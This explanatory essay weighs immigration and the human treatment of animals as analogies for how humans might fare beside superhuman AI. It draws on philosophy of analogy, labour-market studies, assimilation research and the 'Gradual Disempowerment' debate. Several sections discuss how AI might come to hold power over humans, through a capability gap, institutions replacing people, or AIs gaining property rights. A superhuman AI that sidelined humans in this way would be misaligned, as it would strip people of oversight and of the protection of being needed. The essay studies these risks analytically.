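# Immigration and the treatment of animals as models for human relations with superhuman AI

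## The two comparisons and how to test them

Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work, whether or not it is conscious. No society has lived with such systems, so people predicting how humans would fare beside them usually reason from familiar cases. One common comparison is with immigration, where a society admits large numbers of newcomers and then argues about wages, culture and political power. Another is with how humans treat animals, such as the chickens they farm, the gorillas whose forests they clear, and the ants they fail to notice under a building site.

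In the immigration comparison, humans are the hosts and can still decide which AIs to let in. The animal comparison imagines a superhuman AI treating humans as they treat chickens, after humans have already lost power. Both comparisons could therefore be right about different stages of the same process. Both could also mislead, since it is easy to apply a fear from one case to another where the causes that justified it are absent.

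### AI as immigration

The immigration comparison reached a large audience in January 2026, when the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari made it in a World Economic Forum talk at Davos, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He began by claiming that AI is an agent and no longer just a tool. A person decides what to do with a knife, he said, but AI is like a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. The rest of the comparison depends on this claim, since people worry about the loyalty of foreign workers because workers, unlike tools, make choices.

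Harari described AIs as millions of immigrants that cross borders at the speed of light and need no visas. He expected benefits from them, including AI doctors and teachers, and even AI border guards to keep human immigrants out. But he also applied to AI the usual complaints that human immigrants take jobs, change the local culture and may be politically disloyal. He predicted that AIs will take many human jobs and change art, religion and romance in every country, and that parents who object to a child dating an immigrant may see the child date an AI instead. He thought AIs will probably be loyal to a company or government overseas, most likely in the United States or China. He said he was not sure the complaints were true of all human immigrants, but he had no such doubt about AI.

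Harari ended by asking leaders whether they would grant AIs legal personhood, the status that lets a corporation own property, make contracts and sue. He warned that within ten years somebody else would have decided for them. In the discussion afterwards, he cited the Britons who, in legend, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries and lost their country to them. In Brazil, *Uma provocação de Yuval Harari sobre inteligência artificial* (Breternitz, 2026) presented the talk as a provocation about the scale of AI immigration, which it described as far more intense than every earlier wave.

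Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, gave a more systematic version in *AI: Artificial Immigrants* (2026). She wrote that advanced AI is close to the conservative nightmare of immigration. In that nightmare, a society lets in a mass of new agents who don't clearly share its values, because they work cheaply. This undercuts local wages and leaves locals unemployed. Over time the newcomers gain influence in the economy, politics and culture until they control everything, and they sideline even the people who first profited from them. Meanwhile, half the locals befriend the newcomers and try to hand everything over to them.

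Grace takes no position on whether any of this describes foreign humans, but she argues that it does describe AI, and that AI is worse than the nightmare in several ways. AI's values could be radically alien, whereas foreigners presumably share a great deal with their hosts just by being human. AI could undercut local workers by more than any group of workers ever has, and is likely to be much more competent than the people it undercuts. The influx would be enormous. She adds that a country that filled up with foreigners would still be full of people whose lives matter, but if AIs are not conscious, their "lives" are probably worth nothing.

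A few weeks before that list circulated, *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (Grace, 2026) set out the causes Grace thinks are at work, and it is the more useful text for testing the comparison. She separates two changes: a flood of cheap mental labour and a flood of new "guys", her word for agents who act in the world on goals of their own. The first can happen without the second, because a tool can do useful thinking without having any goals. Until now, the only way to make a new agent that mattered strategically was for humans to have a child, so the world's stock of agents changed slowly, even though migration could change the number in one place quickly. AI differs from immigration in that it adds agents to the world's total rather than moving existing people from one place to another.

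Grace doesn't think either change alone would be likely to threaten extinction. Much more mental labour seems good to her, and a more unequal distribution of it seems bad but not fatal. She worries about the combination, in which most of the new labour ends up with the new agents, whose values nobody knows.

Some people who fear human immigrants also use this comparison. Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating 'Algorithmic Immigrants'* covered a 2026 debate in Dallas in which Joe Allen, an ally of the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, used the phrase "algorithmic immigrant" five times. Allen likened a data centre to a mosque in the neighbourhood, and complained that the mosque's worshippers aren't like him and don't want the future he wants. The comparison's users therefore include people who doubt the fears about human immigrants, people who set that question aside, and people who hold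 those fears and extend them to AI.

### AI as the stronger species

Harari had used the animal comparison ten years earlier in *Homo Deus*, where he suggested looking at how humans treat their less intelligent animal cousins to learn how super-intelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary humans. He granted that the analogy was imperfect but called it, in the wording that Quotewise records, "the best archetype we can actually observe rather than just imagine". That passage concerns cyborgs, which are upgraded humans, but elsewhere in the book Harari extended the comparison to software. The blog post *Talk to the Animals* (2017) quotes him suggesting that people have lately grown interested in the fate of lower life forms "perhaps because we are about to become one", and asking whether superhuman programs should then count for more than humans do. *Planet of the Apps* (2016), the Financial Times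 review of the book, raises the question of whether computers will treat people tomorrow as people treat chickens today.

People still use chickens as an example. In 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that anyone who wonders what life is like when you're not the top intelligence should ask a chicken.

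Harari has since used cows to make a different point. In October 2026, IsraelInfo's *Юваль Ной Харари* (2026) reported his explanation that a cow knows about humans but knows nothing of money, markets or stock exchanges, although its life depends on them. Animal rights campaigners could not explain a stock exchange to the cow if they tried. He expects AI to take over finance and administration, since an AI can know all of a bank's transactions and no banker can, and he thinks humans will then live in a world they cannot understand. This version of the comparison rests on the capability gap, meaning how far one party exceeds another in what it can understand, plan and do, and not on cruelty. It also claims that the gap is a difference in kind, which more time, effort or tools would not let the weaker party close, unlike the difference in degree between a slow student and a fast one.

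The most compact statement of the animal comparison is the "second species argument", which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put into two lines in January 2024. The premise is that AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or AIs that can do the full range of human mental work) "would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans", and the conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith thinks this is the most succinct argument for AI risk, and he adds that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He also describes its logic as "very far from airtight" and values it as an aid to intuition. He is right about the logic, because the premise is only that the second species would be more powerful, which doesn't by itself mean it would harm humans. The argument also needs to assume that the second species would want things that conflict with what humans want, or at least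 that it wouldn't much care what happened to humans.

Hostile readers noticed the missing step early. spiked's article on *Homo Deus* (2016) asked why Harari was so convinced that a superhuman race would deliberately make ordinary humans obsolete, and attributed this to his being "an evangelical vegan". His diet is irrelevant, because a vegan can be right about what humans do to chickens and what follows from it. But the article is right that Harari doesn't explain why the change would come about, and the same is true of much of what people have since built on the passage.

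### What makes an analogy a good argument

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the general form of an argument from analogy. A source case, which is familiar, resembles a target case, which is less understood, in certain known respects. The source case has some further feature, so the target case has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and good and bad arguments fit the form equally well.

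In her 1966 book on analogies in science, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts as an important early work, Mary Hesse pictured an argument by analogy as a table with a column for each case. Each row shows a likeness or a difference between the cases, and each column shows how the features of one case are related, especially which cause which. Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets is an example. Like the Earth, Mars orbits the sun, turns on its axis and has at least one moon, so perhaps it also supports life. These features match, but Reid had no reason, from the Earth's column, to think that having a moon or turning on an axis has anything to do with supporting life.

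Adding more likenesses does not necessarily repair this, because some likenesses weaken an argument, as Mars also shows. Biologists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is very cold, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But the argument is stronger for the ancient planet, because cold works against life and the microbes survive in spite of it.

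Hesse therefore required that, in the source case, the feature being inferred be causally connected to the known similarities, with no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case. She also required that the target not be known to lack any essential feature of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls both requirements broadly right but too strict. Benjamin Franklin, for example, knew of twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and correctly predicted from them that metal points would attract lightning too, though he knew of no causal connection between those properties and attraction to points. Which features are essential also depends on what one is trying to infer. Whether AI is conscious matters a great deal to Grace's claim that a world full of AIs might be worth nothing, but has no obvious bearing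 on whether AI can take an accountant's job.

Bartha's test has two parts. First, there must be a clear connection in the source case between the known similarities and the further feature, which shows which features matter. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case, with no known difference that would break it. John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any such template is enough by itself. He argues that similarity alone "authorizes too many inferences" and that the refinements never quite suffice, so the argument has to rest on local facts about each case. This dispute changes little for the comparisons with AI, because both views require finding the mechanism, the chain of causes that produces the outcome in the source case, and then looking for it in the target case.

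The immigration comparison, as Harari and Grace make it, lacks a premise. An argument by analogy needs the source case to have the feature in question, but Harari isn't sure that all human immigrants do what their opponents say, and Grace leaves the matter open. So neither of them reasons from what immigration has done to what AI will do. They describe a feared newcomer and claim that AI fits the description, and they need facts about AI to support that claim. Their comparison also includes an appeal to consistency, that anyone who opposes immigration on these grounds has at least as much reason to worry about AI. That is reasonable, but it should persuade only people who accept the grounds. For everyone else, the record of real immigration is more informative than the feared version. If newcomers in some country did not push wages down, something prevented it, and one can ask whether it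 would also keep AI from pushing wages down.

Nobody disputes that humans farm chickens or clear the forests where gorillas live, so the animal comparison depends on whether the capability gap causes this treatment. Humans kill chickens because they like the meat, they are able to, and most of them don't mind enough to stop. The capability gap explains the ability but not the appetite, and it explains the indifference only if intelligence and indifference go together. A superhuman AI would have the ability more or less by definition, but one would still have to show what it might want that human bodies, labour or land could supply.

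How much any of this matters depends on how strong a conclusion one wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies that give a claim some degree of probability from those that only show it deserves investigation. Reid's critics divided similarly. Susan Stebbing found his argument suggestive because he concluded so little from it, while John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. The second species argument succeeds as a reason to investigate, because the one observed case of a species becoming far more capable than the rest went badly for many of the others. It doesn't establish any probability of disaster, and neither does Harari's phrase about the best archetype, since the best model anyone can observe may still be a poor one.

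According to a textbook rule, several analogies strengthen an argument when they support the same conclusion, but the immigration and animal comparisons mostly support different ones. Losing a job to a cheaper worker and living in a cage are different outcomes with different causes, and evidence for one is hardly evidence for the other.

The table sets the cases side by side. In the column on usefulness, the stronger party is whoever holds power at the start.

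| Case | Capability gap | Shared nature | Origin | Usefulness to the stronger party | Who holds power at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants and their hosts | None between the groups as such | Same species, with the same basic needs and emotions | Born elsewhere; most choose to move | Labour, skills and taxes | The hosts |
| Chickens and humans | Very wide | Both are animals that can suffer; no shared language | Humans bred them from wild birds | Meat and eggs | Humans |
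| Wild animals and humans | Very wide, though narrower for gorillas than for ants | Gorillas are close relatives of humans, ants very distant ones | Evolved without human design | Often little; humans may want the land more than the animal | Humans |
| Superhuman AI and humans | Wide by definition, with AI on top; whether it is a difference in kind is open | No shared biology, but much AI learns from human writing | Humans build it | Mental labour, cheap and in quantity | Humans |

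The AI row matches none of the others. The initial balance of power resembles immigration, since humans hold the territory and let AI in because it is useful to them. The difference in capability resembles the animal cases, but with humans in the animals' position. AI's origin has no counterpart in the other rows. Chickens come closest, since humans shaped them by breeding, but humans were the stronger party in that case and may end up the weaker one with AI.

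The entry on usefulness is the most likely to change. While humans are in charge, it covers what AI can do for them. If power moved to AI, it would have to cover what humans could do for AI. Humans who had something AI wanted would then be closer to the position of chickens, and humans who merely occupied something it wanted would be closer to that of gorillas.

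## Jobs and wages when many new workers arrive

In the simplest model of supply and demand, a large influx of workers lowers wages because employers can choose among more people for the same jobs. The effect on a particular worker depends on whether the newcomers are substitutes or complements for her. A second plumber in a small town is a substitute for the first because they compete for the same work, while a builder is a complement because new houses increase the demand for plumbing. Most groups of newcomers are substitutes for some locals and complements for others, so economists have to measure the overall effect. This is hard because immigrants tend to move to places that already have plenty of jobs.

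### The Mariel boatlift

In April 1980 Fidel Castro announced that Cubans who wanted to leave could sail from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 reached Florida by the autumn, and roughly half settled in Miami. Economists treat the episode as a natural experiment because the Cubans came when Castro opened the port, not because Miami was booming.

David Card's *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market* (1989), published as a journal article in 1990, shaped the field for decades. Card estimated that the boatlift added 7% to Miami's labour force. He used a government household survey to compare Miami with Atlanta, Los Angeles, Houston and Tampa-St. Petersburg from 1979 to 1985. He found virtually no effect on the wages or unemployment of non-Cubans, even the less skilled. Black workers' wages held steady in Miami between 1979 and 1981 but fell in the comparison cities. The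 average Cuban wage fell, but only by about as much as one would expect from including the new arrivals, who earned a third less than other Cubans.

George Borjas, who had himself come from Cuba in 1962, disagreed with Card. In *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* (2017), he argued that one must look at the workers who competed most directly with the newcomers. About 60% of the Mariel Cubans had not finished high school, so the boatlift increased the number of such workers in Miami by 18.4%, and the whole labour force by 8.4%. Among non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 59 without a diploma, he found that wages fell by 10 to 30% and didn't fully recover until 1990. He also objected to Card's comparison cities. Card had chosen them partly because their employment grew like Miami's up to 1984, a period that included years after the boatlift. If the boatlift hurt Miami, that method would select cities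 that were doing badly for some other reason. Between 1979 and 1985, dropouts' wages in Miami fell 22% relative to Card's cities, but 35% relative to four cities whose employment had grown like Miami's before the boatlift.

In *The Labor Market Effects of a Refugee Wave* (2015, final journal version 2019), Peri and Yasenov tried to avoid choosing comparison cities by hand. They built a "synthetic" Miami, a weighted mixture of other cities that matched the real one as closely as possible before the boatlift. They found no significant difference between the two in the wages or unemployment of non-Cuban dropouts from 1981 to 1983. They attributed Borjas's result to noise, because the survey he mainly relied on had on average fewer than 20 suitable men a year in Miami, while theirs usually had around 150 people. Borjas answered that a larger sample doesn't help if it includes women, whose share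 of the workforce was changing, and Hispanics who may have arrived after 1980.

This dispute may never be settled, because the data cover so few people. But it concerns only the workers who most resembled the newcomers. Borjas himself found no unusual fall in wages among Miami's high school graduates. The evidence is therefore consistent with a small effect on the average worker and a possibly large and temporary loss for the closest substitutes. That possible loss is more relevant to superhuman AI, which would be a close substitute for a large share of the workforce.

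### Why Miami could absorb them, and whether AI is similar

One reason is that immigrants buy things. A family that arrives in Miami needs housing, groceries and haircuts, so it creates work as well as doing it. Grace makes the same point about thinking: a larger population supplies more mental labour but also demands more of it. An AI system needs chips, electricity and buildings, but not groceries or haircuts. The money that employers save by using it goes to the AI's owners, or to customers through lower prices, and they spend or invest it, so total spending need not fall. But it is uncertain whether that spending reaches human workers. In 1980 this was close to automatic, because people did nearly all the work in any shop or factory the Cubans bought from.

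Investment also adjusts, because more workers make it profitable to open more workshops and restaurants, which brings the amount of equipment per worker back up. Firms change their methods too. Lewis (2004), in *How Did the Miami Labor Market Absorb the Mariel Immigrants?*, found that after the boatlift people in Miami used computers at work less than people in previously similar cities, even among non-Hispanic workers in the same kinds of job. Firms had moved towards methods that suited the labour they could now get easily. This helped less educated locals, because they offered the same kind of labour as the newcomers. With AI, the same process would lead firms to build data centres and redesign their procedures around machine labour, and humans would benefit only where the new methods still needed them.

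Miami's population grew by 2.5% a year in the 1970s, but growth slowed to 1.4% after April 1980, a sharper slowdown than in the rest of Florida. Card took this as a sign that many people who would otherwise have moved to Miami went somewhere else. Software can be deployed in every city at once, so displaced workers have fewer places to go.

The last reason is that many newcomers complement existing workers. Card suggested that the Mariel Cubans took unskilled jobs in industries such as clothing while earlier immigrants moved up to better ones, and Peri and Yasenov also list complementarity among the likely explanations for their result. Present-day AI seems most like an immigrant in this respect. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht 2026) collects the evidence for optimism. Staff at one large customer-support operation resolved about 15% more issues per hour when they had access to AI, and programmers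 in an experiment finished a task 55.8% faster with an AI assistant. Workers receive 67% of the value added in the American industries that buy the most software relative to their size, compared with 55% in the industries that buy the least. The US government projects 17.9% more software developers in 2034 than in 2024, although Albrecht grants that such projections could be completely wrong.

Other data from the same period are less clear. Noahpinion's *Roundup #78* reports signs that companies have begun to use AI for some codified, entry-level tasks. It also quotes the economist Martha Gimbel, who warned against attributing the strong American productivity figures of 2025 to AI. Averaged over several quarters, productivity had grown about 2.2%, which is good but not unusual, and the government had yet to revise its output figures for the year. The evidence available in 2026 therefore shows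 large gains on particular tasks and perhaps fewer openings for beginners, but no clear fall in overall demand for human work.

None of this tests the superhuman case, because the people in those experiments were directing a tool and knew things it didn't. Albrecht himself points out that a human and an AI working together have to beat the AI alone by enough to cover the human's wage. If the AI is better at every mental part of the job, the human can add only what customers want from a person, what the law reserves for people, and physical work that robots do badly or at greater cost. That could be a lot of work for a while, but it would support human wages for a different reason than the one that applies to programmers today.

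### One influx or a continuing one

The number of arrivals matters as well as their skills. In July 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI risk, compared advanced AI to the arrival of 100 million expert immigrants. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, replied that a single influx does not permanently raise the growth rate. The experts would produce a great deal and some would do research, so growth might run well above normal for a decade or two. After that, useful discoveries would get harder to find, energy and housing would run short, and the experts would start to retire. The country would be richer but growing at about its old rate.

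Crawford is right about a single influx, but AI workers could keep arriving. The profits from the first hundred million could pay for the chips to run the next hundred million, and the cycle could continue unless other shortages stopped it. Human immigrants cannot multiply this quickly, since their children take twenty years to grow up. Miami is therefore also a weaker guide to the effect on wages. Even on Borjas's figures, dropouts' wages there had recovered within about ten years of one shock, but the recovery would have been harder if a new boatlift had arrived every summer, each larger than the last.

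### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

Economists often reply that people will always have something to sell, however good AI becomes, because of comparative advantage. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, provided that each concentrates on what it gives up least to produce. The principle is correct, but it does not guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on.

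Suppose a person needs one ration a day, meaning enough food, shelter and heating to survive. She farms a rented plot, produces the equivalent of two rations a day, pays half a ration in rent and keeps 1.5. Then firms that run AI start bidding for the land to build automated farms and power plants, and her rent rises to 1.4 rations, leaving her 0.6. She could instead write one report a day. The table shows what she and an AI system can each produce in a day, after paying for land and energy.

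| | Reports, if it makes only reports | Rations, if it makes only rations | Rations given up for each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 80 | 0.8 |
| Person | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The AI system is at least a hundred times better than she is at both farming and writing reports. But it gives up 0.8 of a ration for each report it writes, and she gives up only 0.6, so she has the comparative advantage in reports. If she sells a report to the AI's owner for 0.7 of a ration, she gets more than the 0.6 she would have produced by farming. The owner gains too, because buying the report frees the AI to produce 0.8 of a ration. But she needs one ration to survive, so she still starves.

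The AI's arrival harmed her by raising the price of something she needed, which made her alternative to trading worse. The trade itself did her no harm. If she had owned the plot, she could have rented it out for 1.4 rations and sold her report for 0.7, for a total of 2.1, slightly more than the two rations that farming her own land used to yield.

### A model of work after AGI

In the example, nobody would pay her more than 0.8 of a ration for a report, because the AI can write one for that amount. The model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) centers on the same kind of ceiling. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough compute (computing capacity), and that compute grows without limit. If replacing an accountant for a day takes compute that could earn $120 elsewhere, no employer will pay the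 accountant more than $120 a day. In the model, the wage for work that AI also does settles at the output of one extra unit of compute, multiplied by the number of units needed to replicate the worker's skill at its most demanding task. The accountant's pay stops rising with the economy, but it doesn't fall to zero, because compute always has other uses.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as energy and logistics, must keep expanding for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality and the arts, can stay fixed without limiting growth. He shows that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it too. Comparative advantage would not leave any bottleneck entirely to humans, because the supply of human labour is fixed while compute keeps growing. A bottleneck that only humans worked on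 would soon hold back the rest of the economy, making it worthwhile to use compute there too.

Some supplementary work may stay in human hands permanently. Fortune (2026), covering the paper, reported that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. The paper itself raises this only as a possibility for much of today's work. In the model, people keep these jobs because they do them for less than the compute would cost, which is not very comforting.

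Restrepo concludes that after AGI, labour's share of total income falls towards zero, but total wages end up no lower than before and probably higher. He cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations per second and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10^54. On those figures, all human workers together would earn less than a trillionth of a trillionth of total income. Total wages don't fall, he argues, because some of the workers could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. In a competitive market, they must therefore earn at least that much by staying.

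The argument works only if labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. Workers in an AI-free zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them, like the farmer with the rising rent. Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks the danger is limited, because AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and because people own those things as well as their labour. The second reason is true of people as a group but doesn't help anyone who owns only their labour. Individuals could also lose a lot even if the result about total wages holds. If the pace of automation depends on progress in algorithms, a profession can earn high wages until AI learns the last task that only its members could do, and then its pay drops at once to the compute ceiling.

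The model bears on Crawford's objection too. If AI also does the research, output grows faster than compute, by a margin that depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grew 20% a year and ideas got harder to find at a middling rate, output might grow 30% or 40%. Growth stays at that rate rather than exploding, but Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. He leaves out the cycle in which output pays for more chips, and that cycle distinguishes AI from a single wave of immigrants.

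In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of an older argument that an AGI would find it worth trading with humans, much as a human might find it worth trading with ants. The model assumes a competitive market in which people sell their labour freely and keep what they earn. Economics alone cannot decide whether a much stronger party would make and keep agreements on these terms.

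### What happened to working horses

Horses are one well-documented case of a large workforce losing nearly all its work to machines, but the loss came only after decades of growth. By Albrecht's figures, the number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, while canals, railways and the telegraph transformed the economy. In England, the railway between Liverpool and Manchester cut the number of daily coaches from 29 to one within about three years. Railways replaced horses on long journeys but increased the overall demand for them, because passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled in the second half of the nineteenth century.

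The internal combustion engine was different because, after years of improvement, it could do almost everything a horse did. Early tractors were too bulky to work between rows of growing crops, and even in 1940 most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. By 1960, few working horses were left. In Marginal Revolution's *From the comments* (2013), a reader says the number of horses peaked at 26.5 million in 1915, fell to just over 3 million in 1960, and later recovered to about 9 million because people kept more of them as pets.

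The economist John Horton explains that, in the usual account, the value of a horse's work fell below the cost of its feed. This happened even though the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. The horses are a real case of what happens to the report writer in the worked example. Horton doubts that the same story applies to low-skilled workers, since low skill was not the horses' problem. That seems right, but it makes the comparison more worrying for everyone else. Horses were replaced because the engine became a general substitute for their work, and superhuman AI would be a general substitute for skilled mental work too.

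Albrecht rejects the comparison on other grounds. He argues that human workers would be displaced as horses were only if none of the money people spend went to a human at any point in the supply chain. People have spent more on services as they have grown richer, and services employ many people. In experiments he cites, making an artwork exclusive raised its value by 44% if a human had made it and by 21% if an AI had. If AI took over 85% of the economy and labour received 30% of the income from the rest, he calculates, labour would still receive 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of all income.

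Workers' share of income could stay above zero and still leave them badly off. The horse population didn't fall to zero either, with 3 million left in 1960. The 4.5% is also not really a lower bound, because it follows from percentages that Albrecht picked for illustration. If workers receive about 60% of income now, the economy would have to grow more than thirteenfold before 4.5% of it paid them as much in total as they earn today. That much growth is possible with superhuman AI, but then growth would be what maintained workers' incomes, and the taste for human-made things would only keep their share above zero. Albrecht also reports an objection from the economist Philip Trammell, who expects AI to keep inventing new products that compete with human ones for people's money and time. Trammell compares this to original Coca-Cola, whose share of the soda market fell from half to under a fifth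 as new drinks appeared.

A better reason to think humans will fare differently is that horses owned no land or shares. Once their work no longer covered the cost of their feed, they were kept only if their owners liked them. Humans own the land and the data centres, and their governments can tax the income from both and distribute it to people who own neither. That protection lasts only as long as people can enforce their claims, which may get harder once nobody needs their work.

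## Political power, culture and the choice of whom to admit

People enforce claims to land and taxes through courts and governments, and many opponents of immigration fear losing control of those institutions. Newcomers do gain influence in a host society by spending money, opening businesses, bringing their customs, and eventually voting and running for office. In most countries this takes a long time, partly because the hosts decide how many people to let in.

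The United States had almost open borders for Europeans until 1921, when Congress reversed a policy that had lasted for generations and set strict quotas by country of origin. Immigrants made up nearly 15% of the population between 1880 and 1920. Their share fell to 4.7% by 1970 and is now back to nearly 15%, so even at the peaks about 85% of the population was born in the country. Most permanent residents must wait five years before they can apply for citizenship, and they cannot vote in national elections until they have it.

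### How quickly immigrants assimilate

Immigrants' families have usually changed a good deal by the time they have much political power. Newcomers and their descendants come to resemble the host population, a process called assimilation, and economists have measured parts of it over more than a century.

In *Intergenerational Mobility of Immigrants in the US over Two Centuries*, Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues assembled about four million father-son pairs by matching boys in the 1880 and 1910 censuses to their own records thirty years later. For children born around 1980, they used government data on nearly six million people. In every period, children of immigrants who grew up at the 25th percentile of income ended up 5 to 6 percentile ranks above children of US-born parents who started at the same level, and did about as well as those who started 15 to 20 percentiles higher. Children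 of poor Mexican and Dominican immigrants have roughly the same advantage today as children of poor Danish and Swiss immigrants had in 1910.

The older figures cover only white men, and the researchers estimated incomes from occupation, age and state because no census before 1940 recorded earnings. The pattern is consistent enough that these limitations probably don't matter much. Part of the explanation is where the parents chose to live. In the historical data, the advantage halves among children from the same region and disappears among those from the same county, so immigrants seem to have moved to places where anybody's children would have done well. In the modern data, the advantage is only a quarter smaller within the average county. The fathers may also have earned less than their abilities deserved, which left their sons more room to rise.

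A high income doesn't prove that an immigrant shares the hosts' culture. But Abramitzky and Boustan (2024), in *Immigrants and their children assimilate into US society and the US economy*, found that immigrants today adopt American culture at rates comparable to those of the past and are no more likely to be in prison than people born in the country. Earlier immigrants didn't have to hide their origins either. Goldstein and Stecklov (2026), in *How 20th-century immigrants did not have to change their last names*, found from Social Security applications from 1936 to 1970 that few immigrants changed their surnames. Those who did mostly simplified the spelling, as when Papadopoulos became Pappas, and only about 5% concealed their origins, as when Papadopoulos became Pope.

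Assimilation also depends on the hosts. Researchers often measure it by intermarriage because, as *Assimilation and ethnic marriage squeeze in early 20th century America* explains, a mixed marriage shows both that the minority wants to join and that the majority accepts it. Countries differ in this respect. *Where Are the Streets of Gold, and Why?* (Abramitzky and Boustan 2026) reports strong upward mobility for immigrants' children in English-speaking countries but weaker results for sons in continental Europe. The American record therefore shows what can happen under good conditions, which include children growing up among the hosts and employers willing to hire them.

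### Whether the same limits would hold for AI

Of the limits that apply to immigration, the limit on numbers applies least well to AI. A country that admits a million people a year can roughly predict how many immigrants it will have in ten years. A company that has trained an AI model can run as many copies as it has chips for, and no legislature currently votes on the number of copies.

A waiting period for citizenship delays the vote, but AI can influence politics without voting. A minister may ask an AI system which law to pass, have it draft the text, and leave another system to apply the law to individual cases. Citizens may also get their news and arguments from AI. Human immigrants influence politics before they can vote too, but unlike an AI system, each of them can hold only one conversation at a time. In his Davos talk, Harari pointed out that bots have operated on social media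 as if they were people for at least a decade, without being granted citizenship.

Assimilation is harder to judge, because AI starts with an advantage. It learns from human writing, so it is already fluent in the language and familiar with local jokes, laws and manners, which can take an immigrant family a generation. But immigrants' children come to resemble their neighbours because they grow up with them and need to get along with them, whereas an AI system resembles them because a developer trained it to, and the developer can change that in the next version. Intermarriage is also a poor model for relationships with AI. It joins two families and usually produces children who belong to both, but a person who dates an AI doesn't gain a second family, and a company can alter the partner's personality or raise its price.

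Humans, as the hosts, might also be the ones who mostly assimilate. Harari expects that most of the words in people's minds will soon originate in machines, and he worries about children who, from birth, interact more with AI than with people. If he is right, humans and AI could grow more alike without AI adapting to humans at all.

An immigrant's loyalty to her old country tends to weaken as she finds work, buys a home and raises a family in the new one. A developer can retrain its model, so the model's tie to it doesn't weaken with time. Harari expects most AIs to be loyal to the United States or China, so for other countries, admitting them looks more like depending on a foreign supplier than like immigration. Immigrants from one country also hold different opinions about its government, whereas every copy of a model can receive the same update overnight.

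### Why institutions serve people

Under ordinary immigration, members of the host society are also protected because its institutions still need them. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and companies need them as workers and customers. This gives even officials and managers who don't care about the public a reason to keep it healthy, educated and fairly content.

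*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove the protection people get from being needed, without any AI plotting to take power. As machines become better than people at one role after another, each institution has a reason to replace people, and those that refuse lose ground to competitors. People's economic and political losses then reinforce each other, because citizens without earnings have less political influence, and a state that doesn't depend on their earnings has less reason to protect them. Part of the evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens' work.

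The argument also applies to culture. Until now, cultures that made their members unproductive or got them killed tended to lose out to others, so most of the cultures that survived were ones people could live in. If AI does the productive work, a society could adopt ideas that are terrible for humans and still prosper. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an otherwise critical essay, accepts this point.

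The essay's main objection is that the people who own the AI would still have power if the alignment problem were solved, meaning that AI systems reliably did what the people in charge of them intended. Humans would lose their wages, but the owners among them would keep their income. If AIs earned wages too, their owners could keep making copies until those wages fell to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left at more than 50%. The heads of the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and there would be few enough of them to make a deal. The likely result is therefore extreme concentration of power among a few humans. The essay's rough guess is that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either that outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Greenblatt made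 much the same objection when the paper appeared.

Defenders of the paper usually answer that competition penalizes human oversight. If two investment firms had equally good AI, and one let its AI trade freely while the partners at the other insisted on approving each trade, the second firm would be too slow and would lose its clients. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* replies that owners can compete by letting their AIs make money without supervision. The partners need only keep the right to the profits and the ability to replace the AI, neither of which slows down trading.

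This seems right as long as the AI is aligned and cannot own the firm itself. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its co-authors called AIs' lack of rights the most important safeguard on a critic's list, and expected it to start breaking down first. If AIs could own property and keep what they earned, the income would no longer have to go to humans. Another commenter doubted that aligned advisers would help people who don't want advice. An AI that follows a person's wishes may let her avoid thinking about unpleasant things, and she could lose her influence while getting what she asked for each day.

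The objection succeeds against the strongest version of the argument, in which every human loses power even though AI does what its owners want. People who own nothing still face the danger that a few other humans will own all the AIs and no longer need anyone else. That problem has more to do with how property is distributed than with AI's foreignness.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that such scenarios show a society heading for disaster without serious opposition. He notes that they include feedback that makes the decline worse but none that slows it, although people have often resisted new technology and changed its course. He even expects that the anticipation of powerful AI might disrupt society before the AI itself does. Resistance is likely, and some has already begun. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, and tax revolts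 work because governments need the money. People who wait until AI has replaced them will have fewer ways to resist, so Jedlička's point is more reassuring about the early stages than the late ones.

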